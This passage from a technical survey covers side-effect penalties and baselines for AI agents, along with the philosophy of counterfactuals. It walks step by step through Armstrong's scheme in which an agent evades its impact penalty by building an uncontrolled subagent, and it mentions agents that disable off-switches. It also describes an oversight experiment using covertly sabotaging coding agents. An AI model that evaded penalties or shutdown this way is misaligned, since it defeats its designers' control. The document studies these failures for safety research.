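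The case depends on the drone being able to catch the vase. If it couldn't, attainable utility and relative reachability would both fall at the moment of release, because they measure what the agent can still bring about. Both measures miss damage that the agent could still prevent but doesn't.

To close this gap, Krakovna and colleagues use inaction rollouts, simulated futures in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. They run one from the actual state $s_t$ and one from the baseline state $s'_t$, and compare the two all the way along. Let $\tilde{s}_t$ stand for either state, and $\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k}$ for the state that follows it after $k$ no-ops. The rollout value is

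$$RV_x(\tilde{s}_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k}\big),$$

and the deviation is

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big).$$

For relative reachability, $x$ runs over states and $V_x$ is how reachable state $x$ is. For attainable utility, $x$ runs over auxiliary rewards. The weights $w_x$ turn the sum into an average, and $f$ either truncates gains to zero or takes the absolute value. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the discount weights add up to 1.

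Let $V$ be 1 while the drone could still have an intact vase and 0 once the vase has smashed, which happens three steps after the state that follows the release. In the rollout from the baseline, the drone holds on and $V$ stays at 1. In the rollout from the actual state, $V$ is 1 for three terms and 0 afterwards, which gives a value of $1-\gamma^3$. The drone therefore receives a penalty of $\gamma^3$ when it lets go, or 0.73 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. If it then does nothing, both rollouts contain the same fall, so it receives no further penalty.

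Penalizing slow disasters adequately requires a discount factor close to 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the drone's penalty for a vase that took thirty steps to land would be only 0.04. With the absolute value, a drone that later caught the vase would be penalized a second time, since catching it also departs from doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues found the same gap in an example where the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. The auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. In a one-step comparison, an agent that does nothing now goes on to disable the switch at the next step. By their calculation, the penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$. Their fix also uses rollouts but compares them at a single later step, which is simpler to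 compute but misses whatever happens after that step.

### The gridworld experiments

The experiments behind these designs date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. Krakovna and colleagues used gridworlds, which are small simulated floor plans where an agent moves from square to square. They trained the agents with tabular Q-learning, which stores one learned number for each pair of state and action. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration decreasing to zero over the first 9,000, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They used a perfect model of the environment to determine what would happen if the agent did nothing.

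They ran the agents in the sushi belt, the vase belt and a third environment, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and on a slightly longer one it pushes the box sideways. For each combination of baseline, measure and environment, they tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. The failures are more informative than the passes, because a combination that failed did so even at the best of the eight values, while a designer in practice would have no such score for choosing $\beta$.

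| Measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | fails box | fails vase and box | fails box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | fails box | fails box | fails box |
| Relative reachability, discounted | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | fails sushi | passes all | passes all |
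| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | fails sushi | mixed on vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all |

Unreachability fails the box test with every baseline. The agent can't restore the exact earlier state after pushing the box in either direction, so it receives the maximum penalty either way and takes the short route.

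Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation passes the vase test even with the initial inaction baseline, since it never penalizes the intact vase. But this version ignores every reversible change, so a designer who wants to penalize those as well needs the stepwise baseline. The mixed result for truncated attainable utility is probably an accident. The agent avoided offsetting only some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to learning that had not converged. They left out undiscounted attainable utility for a similar reason.

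An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on sushi, 0.98 on the vase and 0 on the box, so only on the box did a penalty prevent a side effect. The other two environments test whether a penalty makes a harmless agent worse. The stepwise baseline's advantage over the initial baseline comes entirely from the vase.

Turner and colleagues varied one design choice at a time in five similar environments. Their full method, with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and the absolute value, passed all five. With the initial inaction baseline, it failed only the test for offsetting. It failed only the off-switch test when they removed rollouts, and also when they counted only losses. With the starting-state baseline, the agent disabled the off-switch and stopped a pallet on its way to a person. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five with the stepwise baseline and the absolute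 value. If so, the choice of baseline would matter more than the choice between the two measures.

### Building a second agent

None of these gridworlds let the agent build anything. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes one that does. An agent A earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary reward, which equals 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button, so A is penalized for any action that changes how well it could get the red button pressed. The parts of a second robot, the subagent, are within A's reach.

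Suppose the red button is a couple of steps away. A first assembles the subagent without legs. A's quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there, so its ability hasn't changed and it incurs no penalty. A then programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and after that to do whatever A wants. This incurs no penalty either, because if A set off for the red button now, it would arrive before the subagent moved. Next A attaches the legs and switches the subagent on, again without penalty, because its own route is as short as before.

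From then on A does nothing. An agent that does nothing receives no penalty under the stepwise baseline, so A's penalty stays at zero while the subagent pursues the blue button without restriction. The running subagent is now part of the baseline, like the village and its water supply. The feature that removes offsetting also means that A is not penalized for the later effects of what it has already set in motion.

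Whether rollouts help depends on which policy they follow. If it is anything other than doing nothing, A can program the subagent to protect A's access to the red button as long as A follows that policy, and otherwise to do as it likes. The simulated futures then look harmless, and the real A, which does nothing, never triggers the restriction. In Krakovna and colleagues' rollouts, A does nothing in both the simulation and reality. The subagent can't tell the two apart, so it has to leave A's access to the red button alone in both. After the subagent is built, the comparison in effect becomes an initial inaction baseline that starts at that moment. A patient subagent could still wait until discounting had made the later steps count for almost nothing or, with Turner and colleagues' single comparison, until the step being compared had passed.

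Even an initial inaction baseline restrains the subagent less than it restrains A. In another of Armstrong's layouts, A starts eight turns from the red button and is penalized whenever it could reach that button in fewer than eight. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so A has to take a winding corridor of 28 turns. A subagent can take the short route in nine. On the way, the subagent could step on the red button in a single move, but A couldn't, and the penalty depends on A's abilities. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the corridor is worth $0.9^{28} \approx 0.05$ to A. If building the subagent takes five turns, building it and sending it by the short route is worth $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$.

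This only works if the subagent does not obey A. If A could order it to go south, A could get the red button pressed in one turn and would be penalized for it. The penalty therefore gives A a reason to build a subagent it does not control, which a designer would strongly want to avoid.

Designers could try to count the subagent's abilities along with A's, but they would first need a test for what a subagent is. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the short path would do the same job, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do if it chose to. Designers could instead penalize changes in how well anyone can reach the red button, but that would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at things.

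A large set of auxiliary rewards makes the trick harder, since the subagent has to leave A's prospects unchanged under every one of them. Building a general-purpose robot might also use up parts that A would need to pursue many of those goals, which would make the penalty large. Armstrong accepts that the constraints multiply, but he answers that a capable subagent can satisfy many at once, and that the plan needs only a smaller penalty than A would incur by doing the job itself, not a penalty of zero.

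Penalties on lost ability work better. If the only legs available are A's own, A loses its access to the red button by giving them away, and it continues to be penalized for that loss under the initial inaction baseline. This favors combining relative reachability, which counts only losses, with the initial inaction baseline, even though that baseline usually encourages offsetting. It also makes the undiscounted version's success in all three gridworlds seem less odd.

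These programs show that a low penalty doesn't guarantee a low impact once an agent can build and program other machines. Armstrong worked them out by hand, in worlds he designed for the purpose, so a trained agent might not find them.

### Adjusting the penalty weight while the agent runs

In 2026 William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adapted attainable utility preservation to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Nobody can compute exact $Q$-values for an agent that edits software, so they replace them with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller model, a simple rule or anything else that gives a number. At each step the main agent has several candidate actions, each with a utility $U(s,a)$, and one of them is a cautious baseline action $a_0$. If $q_i(s,a)$ is the score from overseer $i$, the penalty is

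$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

and the system picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$. The comparison is stepwise, since $a_0$ is an alternative to the current action in a state the agent has already reached. It has no rollouts, so delayed effects count only if the overseers anticipate them.

The weight $\lambda_t$ changes after every step. The designer names a tolerable average loss $\alpha$, observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and updates

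$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.3, a violation raises the weight by 0.27 and a clean step lowers it by 0.03. The weight holds steady when one step in ten is a violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After $t+1$ steps, the average loss is exactly $\alpha + (\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the weight at which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so that the system always chooses $a_0$. If $a_0$ never causes a loss, the weight can't climb more than one update past $\bar\lambda$, which gives

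$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary picks. It requires finitely many states and actions, overseers that score every other candidate at least slightly differently from $a_0$, a starting weight no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, and a designer who sees the true loss after each step. If the designer sees the loss after a bounded delay instead, the bound gains a term that shrinks with time. Overman and Bayati say the bound is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it limits only an average.

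The test used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with small, medium and large budgets of working time. Half the time, at random, the large-budget agent had secret instructions to plant a security hole. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing it with four randomly chosen files. The small-budget patch served as $a_0$.

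| Setting | Patches with a planted hole | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small-budget patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.10$ | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.20$ | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the large-budget patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates track the targets closely, mostly because of the update rule. In a repeat with GPT-5.4 models, a single overseer was enough to get a violation rate of 7.1% against a target of 5%. Good overseers should also raise the share of issues solved, but that gain is small. Suppose a designer ignored the overseers and used the large-budget patch at random 9.1% of the time and the small-budget patch otherwise. That would also plant holes in 5.0% of cases, and it would solve about 13.5% of issues, against 14.3% for the calibrated system, a difference of two or three out of 300 issues.

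The method lost less reward in text-based adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with labels for ethical violations. In one game, with a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, with a target of 10%, they fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed $\lambda$ in a gridworld where the danger varies with the seasons, using real $Q$-values as the overseers. At nearly equal violation rates of about 23%, the reward was 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one.

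This comparison depends on $a_0$ being harmless in every state. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing $a_0$ on the software issues, and the violation rate stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target. But those issues were independent of one another, so no earlier choice could make a later baseline unsafe. Once a vase is falling or a subagent is running, doing nothing is no longer safe, and a higher $\lambda$ only makes the agent choose inaction more often.

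## Comparing with a default policy instead of doing nothing

For some tasks, doing nothing is dangerous from the start. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would let the car run off the road, and the crash would spill any coffee inside. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent can therefore spill the coffee itself without a penalty.

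Suppose the deviation measure tracks two abilities, keeping the coffee in its cup and using the car. Each counts as 1 if the agent still has it and 0 if not. A single no-op causes the crash, so the baseline scores 0 on both. If the measure counts only losses, an agent that steers round the bend and spills the coffee has lost nothing relative to the baseline. If it also counts gains, the agent could halve its penalty by spilling the coffee. Steering without spilling differs from the crash on both abilities, for an average deviation of 1, while steering and spilling differs on only one, for an average of 0.5.

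Rollouts don't remove the problem. Suppose the crash comes slightly later, so that the baseline rollout has two terms with the coffee intact before the car leaves the road. The penalty for spilling the coffee is then $1-\gamma^2$, which is 0.19 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and only 0.008 when $\gamma$ is 0.996. In a parked car it would be 1. The discount factor has to be close to 1 for the penalty to detect slow disasters, but this almost eliminates the penalty for spilling the coffee before a crash.

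Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the baseline should represent a policy under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. Standing still usually meets that condition for a cleaning robot, but not for a car on a highway or anything else that needs continuous control. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task where a sudden interruption does harm.

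Using the initial inaction baseline helps if the agent started in a parked car. But if it took over from a human driver at speed, doing nothing from the starting state also ends in a crash. Lindner and colleagues consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use these penalties there.

The rollout from the actual state has a similar flaw. The agent takes one action and then does nothing, so a robot that jumps can't prepare to land and is penalized for a fall it would have avoided. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in that rollout. But they would still use inaction for the rollout from the baseline, so on a winding road the agent would still be compared with a crash.

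### Why inaction baselines can discourage all action

Lindner and colleagues' second argument is about chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow. Almost any action there leads to a state very different from the one that inaction would have produced, so it gets a large penalty whether or not it does any damage.

Suppose a delivery robot can do its job carefully for a reward of 1 or take a harmful shortcut for 1.2. In a calm environment, the careful route has a deviation of 0.1 and the shortcut 0.6. Any penalty weight $\beta$ between 0.4 and 10 makes the robot choose the careful route. In a chaotic environment, moving alone changes so much that the careful route has a deviation of 0.9 and the shortcut 1. The robot takes the shortcut if $\beta$ is below 1.2 and stays put if it is above, so no value of $\beta$ makes it take the careful route.

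How much this matters depends on which actions the environment is sensitive to. If only firing a weapon has such large effects, a penalty that discourages firing barely limits the agent's usefulness. But if moving has them too, the penalty keeps the agent from doing ordinary work. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee more of the differences. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to describe the world more coarsely helps, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a change in the weather would still show up in a coarse description, and that an advanced system might replace its designers' description with a finer one.

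The argument is strongest against measures that compare states feature by feature. Different weather next month barely changes what an agent can achieve, so a measure based on abilities would mostly ignore it. Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) makes a similar point in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, using the example of a car that might hit a pedestrian or startle a pigeon. Hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options, so measures based on options penalize it more.

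Replacing the no-op with a better policy would not solve this second problem. Driving along the same road a few centimeters further to the left also leads to different weather. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under the baseline's, averaged over outside disturbances. They knew of no penalty that did this in practice.

### Other policies that could serve as the default

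The penalty formula can take its baseline state from a default policy, a chosen course of ordinary or safe behavior, instead of from a no-op. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. The coffee would then have stayed in its cup in the baseline, so the agent would receive the full penalty for spilling it. But "follow the road" doesn't apply to a robot arm or a program that trades shares, and Krakovna and colleagues expect such a default to be hard to define without reference to the task.

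Designers can write a safe policy by hand if they know the task well, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. The small-budget software patch in Overman and Bayati's experiment was this kind of task-specific default. If designers also use an active default policy for rollouts, they reopen the loophole in Armstrong's subagent example.

In a comment on Vika's post, Alex Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op at each state. The main agent would then improve on this weaker policy, while the penalty kept the agent from deviating too far from it. This avoids writing rules by hand, but any damage the weaker policy does becomes part of the baseline. For example, if the weaker policy is a clumsy driver that spills the coffee on every other bend, the expected penalty for spilling it falls by half.

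Another possible baseline is what people expected the agent to do. This fits how we judge other drivers. We expect them to drive normally, and we notice when they don't. We don't usually think that they have a huge effect on us by staying awake, although we would be stuck behind a pile-up if they all lost consciousness. Nor do we compare ordinary traffic with the empty road we would have if everyone else left their cars at home.

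Comparing an agent's behavior with what people expected seems to capture what they find significant, but it has problems as a baseline for a penalty. Expectations differ between people, and one person may have no definite expectation. Collecting them would take a lot of human input, and the designer would still have to model a world in which the agent had behaved as expected. Low expectations are also a risk, because a delivery robot that everyone expects to scratch doors would not be penalized for scratching them.

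A designer could also compare the agent with a person doing the same job. When an agent takes over a moving car, the obvious alternative is that the human driver keeps driving, not that nobody steers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* allows this kind of comparison. Its reference value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, which can include improvements they would continue to make for themselves. Performance below that value counts as detrimental. To use this kind of baseline, the designer would have to predict what the person would have done, including their mistakes.

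### Harm as a comparison with a default action

Formal accounts of harm face the same choice. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson turn this into a quantity that a machine can calculate. They compare the action with a chosen default action, although the philosophical wording suggests comparing it with no action at all. The default might be a placebo when assessing a medicine, and would be the standard clinical policy when assessing a negligent medical decision.

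Let $a$ be the action taken, $\bar a$ the default action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the actual outcome and $U$ the utility of the person affected. When there are finitely many outcomes, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\big\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\big\}.$$

$Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and $y^*$ ranges over its possible values. The maximum removes cases where the person would have been no better off under the default, so a benefit in one case can't cancel a harm in another. The probability depends on what actually happened to this person, so calculating it requires a structural causal model, not just averages from a trial.

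Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so its survival rate is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so its survival rate is also 0.8. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, Treatment 1 causes no harm, because everyone who would have survived untreated still survives. Treatment 2 kills one patient in five, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Its expected benefit is also 0.1 larger, at 0.4 against 0.3, which offsets the harm and makes the survival rates equal.

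An agent that maximizes survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore replace the utility $U$ with $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is now the agent's aversion to harm. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the agent choose Treatment 1. The term $\lambda h$ has the same form as a side-effect penalty that counts only losses. The main difference is that it measures the deviation by the person's own utility, which side-effect penalties are meant to work without.

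The expected harm depends heavily on the default. Suppose Treatment 1 is standard care and we use it as the default. A doctor who gives no treatment then causes an expected harm of $0.8-0.5 = 0.3$, because Treatment 1 would have saved three more patients in ten and killed none. If the default is no treatment, the same decision causes no harm.

In another example from Richens and colleagues, the default is to leave a person's own decision alone. Alice has invested \$80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can leave the investment as it is, multiply it by up to 20, make a trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel it and give her back the \$80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a \$100 loss into a \$2,000 loss. One that penalizes variance never chooses the certain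 \$10, because it can't distinguish the market's fluctuations from losses it caused.

The trade causes no harm, since Alice ends up \$10 better off whatever the market does. Each multiple of the investment beyond the first adds about \$8.33 of expected harm. An assistant that subtracts $\lambda$ times the expected harm therefore prefers the trade once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12. Below that, it still multiplies Alice's investment, so the weight has to be chosen well even with a sensible default.

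### Braking as a default in reinforcement learning

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, apply counterfactual harm to vehicles that learn to drive in simulation. A common way to train a safe agent is to raise the penalty for breaking a safety constraint until the agent stops breaking it. If a truck starts too fast to avoid hitting a wall, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and the penalty keeps rising until it disrupts learning. Vaskov and colleagues instead penalize the agent only for violations that a default policy would have avoided or made less severe.

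Let $g$ be a number that is positive when the vehicle violates the constraint. $G^\pi$ is the worst discounted value of $g$ that follows from a state under the learned policy $\pi$, and $G^\mu$ is the worst that would have followed under the default policy $\mu$, with the same disturbances. The harm from that state is

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; G^\pi - \max(0, G^\mu)\big)\Big].$$

If braking would have led to a collision of severity 2, an agent that has a collision of severity 5 causes a harm of 3, and one that keeps the severity to 2 causes none. If braking would have avoided the wall by a wide margin, the agent may pass closer to the wall as long as it doesn't touch it. Training requires the expected worst harm over a run to be zero.

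They tested this on a rover in a U-shaped corridor with uncertain friction and on a tractor-trailer that had to park. Both defaults braked as hard as possible, while the rover's also steered toward the middle and the truck's kept its wheels at the same angle. Each test used 20,000 starting states, and the default would have broken the constraint from half of the rover's and 22% of the truck's. Among the starts where the default would have been safe, "Stayed safe" in the table is the share where the learned policy was also safe, and "Reached goal" is the share where it reached the goal safely.

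| Training constraint | Rover: stayed safe | Rover: reached goal | Rover: caused harm | Truck: stayed safe | Truck: reached goal | Truck: caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification (earlier method) | 96% | 95% | 6% | 93% | 90% | 18% |
| Instantaneous Constrained RL (earlier method) | 93% | 93% | 9% | 90% | 89% | 20% |
| Average violation no worse than default's | 96% | 96% | 6% | 80% | 79% | 23% |
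| Average chance of violation no worse than default's | 97% | 97% | 4% | 93% | 92% | 19% |
| No harm, by size | 96% | 96% | 5% | 94% | 93% | 11% |
| No harm, by probability | 99% | 99% | 2% | 93% | 93% | 17% |

The harm constraint did best in both environments, but limiting the probability of harm worked better for the rover, while limiting the size of the harm worked better for the truck. Vaskov and colleagues explain that a truck can often avoid harm only by braking at exactly the maximum, which their learning algorithm rarely tries. The result for average violations shows why the comparison with the default has to be made case by case, since an agent can do better on average by avoiding many crashes that braking wouldn't have prevented, while causing others that braking would have prevented.

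Some of the margins are small, and one other method also kept 94% of the trucks safe. The harm measure favors agents trained to reduce harm, because both use the same default. But the truck trained to limit the size of harm also had the fewest and least severe violations overall, and the measure of violations doesn't depend on the default. The truck could also do better than its crude default, and in 9% of cases it stayed safe where braking would have failed.

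These results support using a default policy when designers can say in advance what counts as damage. Vaskov and colleagues gave their agents a constraint against collisions, hand-written defaults, and a simulator that could replay the same disturbances. This setup would protect the coffee only if someone added a constraint for it.

### Default or norm

Side-effect penalties were supposed to spare designers from specifying everything people care about, but choosing a default policy seems to require that work again. A designer who compares a car's behavior with that of a car that follows the road, rather than one that crashes, has already decided that following the road is better.

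Krakovna answered a version of this objection in the comments on her 2020 post. In one of her examples, a car is already moving at a constant speed toward a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, and it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing. A commenter, adamShimi, asked whether the penalty should assign a value to the baseline, since the baseline is only sometimes what should happen. Krakovna replied that a baseline indicates what happens by default, not what ought to happen, and that its purpose is to prevent interference. Specifying what ought to happen usually requires human input for each environment, which these penalties are meant to avoid. She added that if an agent has never been deployed and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

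This answer works well for the sushi belt, where the person eats the dish whether or not anyone approves and the designer only needs to predict it. It works less well for a car that is already moving because the agent accelerated, and it doesn't tell a designer which default policy to choose. If nobody steers, the car crashes, and designers reject that baseline because crashes are bad. Turner suggested in the same discussion that a weaker trained policy could help encode "what should happen normally", which is closer to a norm than to a prediction. The medical defaults differ in the same way. A placebo shows what would happen without the drug, while standard clinical policy is what a competent doctor ought to do.

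Keeping the no-op wouldn't avoid human judgment either. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Although this baseline is harmless, the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed with AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human values. She didn't think values had to be kept out, and suggested they could enter through how the measure represents the world or weights different options. She was unsure whether this would be easier than learning human values in general, but thought a separate penalty might at least make the reward function easier to interpret.

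Choosing a default takes less judgment than listing everything that matters. The designer needs one course of action that is tolerable in the situations the agent will meet, and doesn't have to rank the others. For Vaskov and colleagues' truck, the default was to brake hard and hold the wheel still. The equivalent is much less clear for an agent that manages a company's software, where stopping halfway through a task can do as much damage as finishing it.

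## The view that a counterfactual needs a small miracle

In a deterministic world, anyone who accepts Closure and supposes that an event had gone differently must also suppose that the past was different or that a law of nature was broken. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, supposes that a law was broken, because he wants to respect an asymmetry in ordinary reasoning. If he had typed different words today, the page would have different words on it tomorrow, but it is hard to say anything definite about how yesterday would have differed.

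In some conversations, people evaluate a counterfactual by supposing that the past was different. For example, Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts the second line of reasoning in special contexts. In the standard context, which is the only one his theory covers, he thinks the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcomes his pride.

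### Nixon's button and the four criteria

A possible world is a complete way history could have gone. On Lewis's general account, "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds if some possible world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

The philosopher Kit Fine objected with a case in which President Nixon has a button wired to launch the US nuclear arsenal but never presses it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, so judging the counterfactual by similarity seems to give the wrong answer.

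Lewis replied that the similarity behind counterfactuals need not be the kind people judge offhand. He started from counterfactuals that are plainly true and looked for a similarity relation that would make them so. It has four criteria, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid big violations of the actual laws, the kind that involve many different breaches in many places.
2. Maximize the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly.
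3. Avoid small, local violations too.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things people care about greatly.

He then compared four worlds where Nixon presses the button, assuming that the launch system is automatic and nobody can stop it.

| World | Before the press | Violations of actual law | After the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Exact match until shortly before | One small one: a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain | Nuclear holocaust |
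| Dead wire | Exact match until shortly before | Two small ones: the neurons fire, then the signal vanishes | No holocaust, but the press leaves traces |
| Cover-up | Exact match until shortly before | One small and one huge | Exact match again, forever |
| No miracle | No exact match at any time | None | No exact match at any time |

The dead-wire world never matches ours exactly again. Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the wire is slightly warm, and light reflected from his finger is travelling into space. The dead-wire world therefore has no advantage over the war world on the second criterion, and its extra miracle counts against it on the third. Its one advantage, the absence of a holocaust, falls under the fourth.

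The cover-up world matches ours again only because a second miracle removes every trace. Rearranging the magnetized grains on a tape recorder takes a different kind of violation from cooling a wire or falsifying a memory, so this miracle is huge and the world fails on the first criterion. The no-miracle world fails on the second because it matches ours nowhere. The war world is therefore the closest to ours, and Fine's counterfactual comes out true.

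The Nixon case doesn't establish the whole ranking, however. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, points out that a theory with no miracles would handle it too. Such a theory would rule out the dead wire and the cover-up, and the launch system would operate according to the laws of nature. The only reason to let Nixon's neurons misfire is to keep the past as it was, and keeping the past fixed needs its own defense.

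### Why Lewis rejects a different past

Lewis defines determinism so that two worlds obeying the same deterministic laws are exactly alike either at all times or at none. If our laws are deterministic, a world that obeys them but where Nixon presses the button must differ from ours even in the remote past. The definition doesn't settle how large those differences are, but Lewis sees no guarantee that they would shrink to something as minor as a few displaced molecules as one goes further back. He finds it hard to imagine two deterministic worlds anything like ours staying only slightly different for long, because small differences have so many opportunities to cause larger ones.

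He describes how this could happen after the wire goes dead. Nixon's memoirs might be a little more sanctimonious, which would affect the characters of a few hundred readers, a few of whom would make different decisions at crucial moments. If differences grow in the same way going backward, then supposing that Nixon pressed a button means supposing a different nineteenth century. Lewis adds, following an earlier remark of Bennett's, that counterfactuals would then be useless, because we know far too little to work out which are true.

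This is an argument from plausibility, and Dorr disputes the claim that the differences must become large. Bennett withdrew his remark, saying he had confused working backward from the laws with looking up what actually happened. He also thinks the story of the quarrel proves nothing about time. The two conclusions conflict because we reach one by keeping Jack's anger and ignoring Jim's pride, and the other by doing the reverse. Keeping both gives a world where Jim asks because he has forgotten the quarrel, and Jack still refuses.

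### Pearl's surgery on a causal model

Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, describes an intervention as "mini-surgery" that replaces a single equation. He equates this surgery with Lewis's little miracle, and says it makes precise the idea of a minimal deviation from actuality.

He supports the comparison with a proof about imaging, Lewis's method for working out how probable things would be under a supposition. Conditioning rules out the worlds where the supposition is false and shares their probability among all the remaining worlds. Imaging instead moves the probability of each excluded world to the worlds closest to it where the supposition is true. Pearl shows that imaging gives the same result as surgery if two conditions hold: the closest worlds are those with the same history up to the action, and they receive probability in proportion to what they already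 had. If $z$ stands for the variables the action doesn't affect and $y$ for those it may affect, both methods give

$$P(x^*, y, z \mid do(X{=}x^*)) = \frac{P(x^*, y, z)}{P(x^* \mid z)}.$$

In the barometer example, low pressure and a storm again occur on the same three days in ten. If the barometer reads correctly only nine times in ten, the probability of low pressure with a high reading is 0.03, and that of high pressure with a high reading is 0.63. Conditioning on a high reading makes the probability of a storm 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05. Imaging moves the 0.27 for days with low pressure and a low reading to days with low pressure and a high reading, so the probability of a storm is 0.30. The formula gives the same result, 0.03 divided by 0.1.

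The equivalence depends on the first condition, which keeps the past fixed by assumption. Lewis hoped to derive a fixed past from criteria that don't mention the direction of time.

Pearl objects to how much freedom similarity allows, not to the breaking of laws. Closest-world theories give a truth value to any counterfactual, including one that begins "if the taxi had taken us to either of the other two restaurants". Suppose drivers take 80% of customers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others. Imaging gives the second and third restaurants an equal chance. But those percentages could arise because one driver in ten takes everyone to the third, while the rest take eight customers in nine to the first and one in nine to the second. If each driver had avoided the first restaurant and otherwise kept the same preferences, the second would have had a 90% chance. A structural model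 gives no answer until someone specifies how the drivers would choose, and Pearl considers this a useful warning that the question is ambiguous.

### The bump and the transition period

Surgery changes a variable at the moment of the action and leaves everything earlier unchanged. In real events, such a change would often be absurdly abrupt. In Lewis's example, a match lies motionless a foot from the striking surface until time $t$. If someone had struck it at $t$, it would not have crossed that foot instantly. Lewis therefore allows a transition period, a short stretch before the supposed event in which history may already differ from what actually happened.

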